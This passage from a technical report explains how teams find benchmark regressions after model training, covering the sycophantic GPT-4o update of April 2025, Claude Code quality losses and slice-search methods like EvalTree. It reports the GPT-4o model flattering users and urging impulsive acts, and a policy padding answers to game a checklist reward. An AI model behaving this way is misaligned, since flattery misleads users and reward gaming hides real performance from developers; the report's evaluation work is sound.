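| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Rufus-Air before preference training | 83.1% | 38.6% | 60.8% |
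| Rufus-Air, final | 89.1% | 53.0% | 71.1% |

The final Rufus-Air leads by 13 points on average but trails by 7 on creative writing. Before the last stage, it trailed by almost 22 on creative writing while still slightly ahead on average. None of the six earlier reinforcement learning stages targeted creative writing, and nobody measured it during them, so we can't tell whether they made the model's writing worse or it was never good.

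Preference training recovered most of the gap, so here it helped the neglected slice. The size of the benefit to readers is less certain, because both columns depend on a single model judge, and the small judges discussed earlier barely matched human judgments of writing.

The Rufus-Air team also found that a reward can directly make writing worse. In the instruction-following stage, Chang and colleagues scored each answer against a list of conditions. When the lists included optional extras and ran to about ten conditions per prompt, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers aimed at meeting as many conditions as possible. The team fixed this by listing only required conditions and rewarding an answer only if it met all of them. The policy's final answers then became shorter during training. A team that scored its writing slice with a similar checklist of desirable points would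 have counted the padded answers as an improvement.

### When training improves other abilities

Preference training doesn't always reduce other abilities. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes at Anthropic and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models scored much lower after preference training, a loss the paper calls a severe alignment tax. The two largest, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on average when the prompts contained no solved examples, and matched the models without preference training when they did. Preference training may therefore have helped mostly by making the large models better at working out what a prompt asks for, which solved examples would make clear anyway.

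Preference training also improved coding. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that models already fine-tuned on Python solved more programming problems after training on ordinary conversational preferences. They attribute this to better instruction following in general.

The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The average over the seven benchmarks still rose, so even this evidence for gains without losses includes a factual slice that did not follow the average.

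More recent work finds that reinforcement learning can help factual recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary chat model and a version trained to reason at length before answering. When asked directly, the reasoning versions did at least as well on every test. On a multiple-choice test of medical codes, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 77.8% and its chat model 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to work down through the hierarchy of codes, from chapter to section to code, the gap shrank from 24 points to 7. The chat model apparently had much of the knowledge but was bad at retrieving it.

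Released models differ in many ways, so they also ran a controlled test. They trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts it had probably never seen, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested it on other kinds of fact that are common in training text but that it had failed to recall in three attempts. It answered 10.1% of these correctly after reinforcement learning and 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning. Regression to the mean made some improvement likely, but it applied equally to both methods, so it doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap depended on the model repeatedly generating new answers and training on them, since training on one fixed batch of its own correct answers reached only 2.4%.

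This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve access to knowledge, but it can't rule out losses. The test set contained only facts that the model had got wrong, so it couldn't reveal whether the model forgot facts it had known. The scoring also counts a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer, so a model could score higher by recalling more facts while also making more false claims.

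Model size can't fully explain why some projects lost benchmark performance and others didn't. InstructGPT's loss on SQuAD was 11 points for the smallest model and 18 for the largest, the opposite of Anthropic's pattern. The choice of benchmarks explains only part of the disagreement. Anthropic's seven included no translation and no questions about a supplied passage, the tasks where InstructGPT lost most. But both teams used HellaSwag, where preference training without pretraining text lowered the largest InstructGPT model's score, while Anthropic's large models improved. Anthropic also used much larger reward models, up to 52 billion parameters against OpenAI's 6 billion, and had no separate supervised stage like InstructGPT's, so comparing the two projects can't isolate a cause.

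Rufus-Air offers a closer comparison, between stages of one project. In the stage that taught general tool use, a program checked whether each task had succeeded. Scores rose on all four benchmarks that the team monitored for side effects, by 0.5 points on competition maths, 1.4 on instruction following, 2.2 on programming and 3.0 on science. In the next stage, the reward came from running tests on code. Programming rose by 2.3 points, while maths and instruction following each fell by less than half a point. The reported damage came in the trials with a learned reward model, on prompts that it scored badly or that the team had not cleaned. The stages also differed in their tasks and starting points, so this is not a controlled test of the reward.

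A reliable reward does not prevent every loss, as the switch to English in Gnani.AI's model showed. Reading comprehension and translation were similarly at risk in InstructGPT because they made up little of what people compared. The abilities most at risk seem to be those that the reward can't judge or that the training prompts rarely use. A team can list these abilities before a run starts and give each a slice large enough to show a loss.

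## Regressions in slices that nobody defined

The losses described so far were found because somebody had a benchmark or a slice for them. A model can also get worse in a way that none of the team's tests cover. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily.

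### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

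Changes that are harmless alone can together make the reward favor flattery. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, and two new signals each give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If one new signal gets a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525, still below the honest answer's 0.6. If both get a quarter, it scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, which is above 0.6. Testing each change separately would not reveal this. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

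Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the results of an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but no evaluation in its launch process measured it. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts.

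The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward was built from. A model trained to get good ratings should get them in the test, whether or not its answers have improved. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the new reward was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. In a chat product, the users who rate answers also wrote the prompts.

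The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch review and to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough measure or the testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over its testers' concerns, though this is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned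 out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good releases the new policy would delay.

### What a sycophancy slice could have shown

A sycophancy slice can use pairs of prompts that differ only in what the user seems to want to hear. One version asks for an opinion of a business plan, and the other adds that the user has just quit their job to pursue it. The plan's prospects are the same, so the model's assessment of them should be too. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. Each test applies a rule for how a particular change to the input should affect the output, so it needs no reference answer. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applied ten such rules to three updates of text classifiers and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

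Such a slice can be small if the change is large. If the old model agrees with a user's false claim on 10% of prompts and the new one does so on 25%, about 100 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has not said how much more sycophantic the update was, so the number of prompts needed could be much higher or lower.

The scoring would matter as much as the prompts. If the judge were a user, or a model trained to predict what users like, the sycophantic answers could win and the slice would show an improvement. Checking whether the assessment changed between the two versions avoids this. The slice also needs prompts where the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

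Even a well-built slice could have missed much of what went wrong. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. A model can resist false claims about geography and still encourage a furious user to send an email they'll regret. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and single prompts with no stored history can't reproduce that effect.

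Nobody had made this slice part of the launch process, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A team with a document like this can check that each rule in it has a slice. That check would have exposed this gap, but it can't find problems that nobody has written down.

### Claude Code: a loss outside the first tests

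Changes made after training can cause the same kind of loss. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes. One was an instruction to keep the text between the model's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic's evaluations showed no regressions over several weeks of testing, so it released the instruction on 16 April. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and tested the effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

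This supports testing more broadly, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations the broader set contained or how many tasks were in the one that showed the drop, and a search through many evaluations will turn up some drops by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, but both were tested on the same tasks, so the results aren't fully independent. Detecting a drop this small also takes many tasks. If a model passes 80% of tasks and attempts each one once, a team needs about 1,400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop.

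Another of the three changes is a clearer example of an undefined slice. Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Only a slice that included sessions idle for over an hour could have caught it, so slicing by topic or language would not have helped.

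Users noticed first in both cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic admitted the problem after weeks of complaints, having at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

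### Searching the results for weak groups

A team can search its existing results for groups of prompts on which the new model does badly, instead of waiting for complaints. Predicting such prompts without scoring them would take less work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals, available when a model answers, that would identify questions the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and found none that works everywhere.

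The earliest methods searched tables. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which defines a slice by the values in a table's columns, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". It starts with single values and adds more as needed. To report a slice, it requires a statistically significant difference from the rest of the data and a large enough *effect size*,

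$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\bar\ell_S - \bar\ell_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average error score and σ² its variance. An effect size of 1 means that the slice and the rest are one standard deviation apart. One model that predicted people's incomes had an average error score of 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 with doctorates. To find regressions, Chung and colleagues suggest replacing each example's error with the new model's error minus the old one's.

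Images and free text have no columns to slice by. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, instead converted each image into an embedding, grouped images with similar embeddings and similar errors, and chose the phrase that best described each group. They tested the method in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice where the model did poorly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its first-choice description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give its users a false sense of security. Their tests used image and medical classifiers, so the success rate may not carry over to language models.

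### EvalTree, step by step

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, adapted the idea to language models by grouping prompts according to the skill they require. Their method builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt with a reference answer and writes a short phrase naming the skill needed, leaving out the prompt's details.
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
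3. A clustering program splits the prompts into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. It then splits each group in the same way, and continues until no split is worthwhile.
4. A language model works back up the tree and writes a description of each group from the descriptions of its subgroups.

The program then searches from the top of the tree for groups that score significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports such a group only if every subgroup with at least 20 prompts also scores significantly below it. Otherwise it searches within the group for a more specific weakness.

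Suppose the tree divides the running example's 150 coding prompts into three subgroups and the threshold is a 50% win rate. For simplicity, count the slice's 63 points as 63 wins and the other 87 prompts as losses.

| Group | Prompts | Wins | Win rate | p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coding | 150 | 63 | 42% | 0.03 |
| Short functions | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Database queries | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.32 |
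| Debugging | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.003 |

The win rate for coding as a whole is significantly below 50%, but the win rates for short functions and database queries are not, so the search continues and returns debugging as the slice that regressed. This is more useful to the developers than "coding got worse".

To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with ten known weaknesses on the MATH problems. It solved 70% of ordinary problems and 14% of those that involved a weakness. When each method named ten weak groups, EvalTree's F1 was 0.75, against 0.64 and 0.52 for two earlier methods. On average, 71% of the problems in a group EvalTree reported involved a planted weakness, and its groups covered 81% of the problems for each weakness. But the 56-point gap is far larger than the losses in this report, most of which would be much harder to find. The same language model also wrote the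 skill phrases and decided which problems belonged to each weakness, which may have helped EvalTree.

The search can raise many false alarms. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of groups tested, and suggest a stricter threshold instead. For win rates, they have a judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and count the two verdicts as separate results. If the two verdicts always agree, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 12% of the time. Averaging the two verdicts before testing would avoid this.

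A weak group can also reveal a problem with the judges. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, EvalTree found a group about sensitive communication in which small, old models ranked well above GPT-4. Almost 20% of the prompts in this group were toxic, compared with under 5% overall. When only one of the two answers to a prompt in the group was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time, and GPT-4 ranked lower partly because it refused requests.

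This kind of search would probably have missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update. If few prompts in the evaluation set invited flattery, they would not have formed a group, and if the judges liked being flattered, any group that did form would have looked like a strength. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) instead looks for any systematic difference between two models' answers, good or bad. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers to similar prompts and describes a possible difference between the two models. It could propose "praises the user's plan more often" before anyone decides whether that is an improvement. The prompts still have to give the models a chance to behave differently.

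### Why a discovered slice needs new prompts

A group that a search picked out for its bad result will usually look worse than it is, because of regression to the mean. If a search covers 20 groups of 50 prompts each and nothing has really changed, the worst group's win rate will still average about 37%. As with any flagged slice, only fresh prompts can show whether the loss is real.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* divides the prompts for each context into two parts before the search, then uses one part to propose differences and the other to test them. Zeng and colleagues similarly split the 5,000 MATH problems into 4,000 for finding weak groups and 1,000 for checking them. The models' scores on new problems from the weak groups generally stayed below the threshold, so most of those groups were real weaknesses.

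Zeng and colleagues sort each new prompt into the tree by comparing its skill phrase with the centre of each group and moving down to the nearest one at every level. Prompts sorted this way test whether the model is weak on the group itself. A team can instead write new prompts from the group's description, such as "debugging", which also tests whether the description is right. For example, the model may have done badly on the 50 debugging prompts because most of them contained very long programs. The loss would then reappear on new prompts sorted by the tree, if they were also long, but not on short debugging prompts written for the test. A team that used only the short ones would wrongly dismiss the loss as chance.

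The confirming sample should be large enough to detect a smaller loss than the one the search found. The debugging group's measured win rate was 30%, but if the true rate is 40%, a one-sided test needs 153 new prompts, as calculated earlier. The team should settle the group's definition before collecting the prompts, and whoever assigns prompts to the group should not see the results. Because the new sample tests only one group, the team does not need to correct for the others that the search examined.

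### When a slice becomes a target

Once a team has confirmed a weak slice, it can try to fix it by training on examples that target the weakness. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 128 examples written to address weaknesses that EvalTree had found. Accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about two and a half times the gain from the same number of general maths examples. They measured this on problems that hadn't been used to find the weaknesses, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the gain.

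A slice can also become a target without any of its prompts entering the training data. If a team keeps choosing checkpoints by their scores on the same prompts, it gradually selects for whatever suits those prompts. Picking once from a fixed list of equally good checkpoints introduces limited bias, which grows from the 1.5 standard errors calculated earlier for the best of ten to only 2.5 with 100 checkpoints and 3.2 with 1,000.

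Repeated rounds can do more harm, because each round starts from the previous winner. Suppose a team tries ten variants per round, all truly as good at coding as the last winner. Each variant's win rate on the 150 coding prompts still shifts by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, because training changes which of those prompts it handles well. The best of the ten gains about 3 points, and the next round's variants inherit that gain. After five rounds, the measured win rate has risen from 42% to about 57%, while the win rate on other coding prompts is still 42%. Real variants differ in quality and may lose some of the chance gains they inherit, so the effect would usually be smaller. But the team couldn't tell from the coding slice's results alone how much of the 15-point gain was real.

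The remedy is to divide each slice at random into a development part and a held-back part, much like AILuminate's practice and hidden sets. Developers can look at the development part as often as they like, but run the held-back part only on a model they are considering for release. Comparing win rates on the two parts can reveal tuning to the development prompts, but the comparison is imprecise for a single slice. With 200 prompts in each part, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more is likely to be detected. Averaging the gap over ten separate slices lowers the detectable gap to about 4.5 points, which is enough to reveal such tuning if it is common across slices.

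When a model fails the release test, developers may read its bad answers to held-back prompts and change the training to correct them. Those prompts have then influenced the next model, so they should move to the development part and be replaced by new prompts with the same definition. As with any change to a frozen set, the old model must also answer the new prompts.

Some of the replacements should reflect recent use, because people's requests change. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A team that checks the share of requests labelled "other" before each release may notice such a change before users report a problem.
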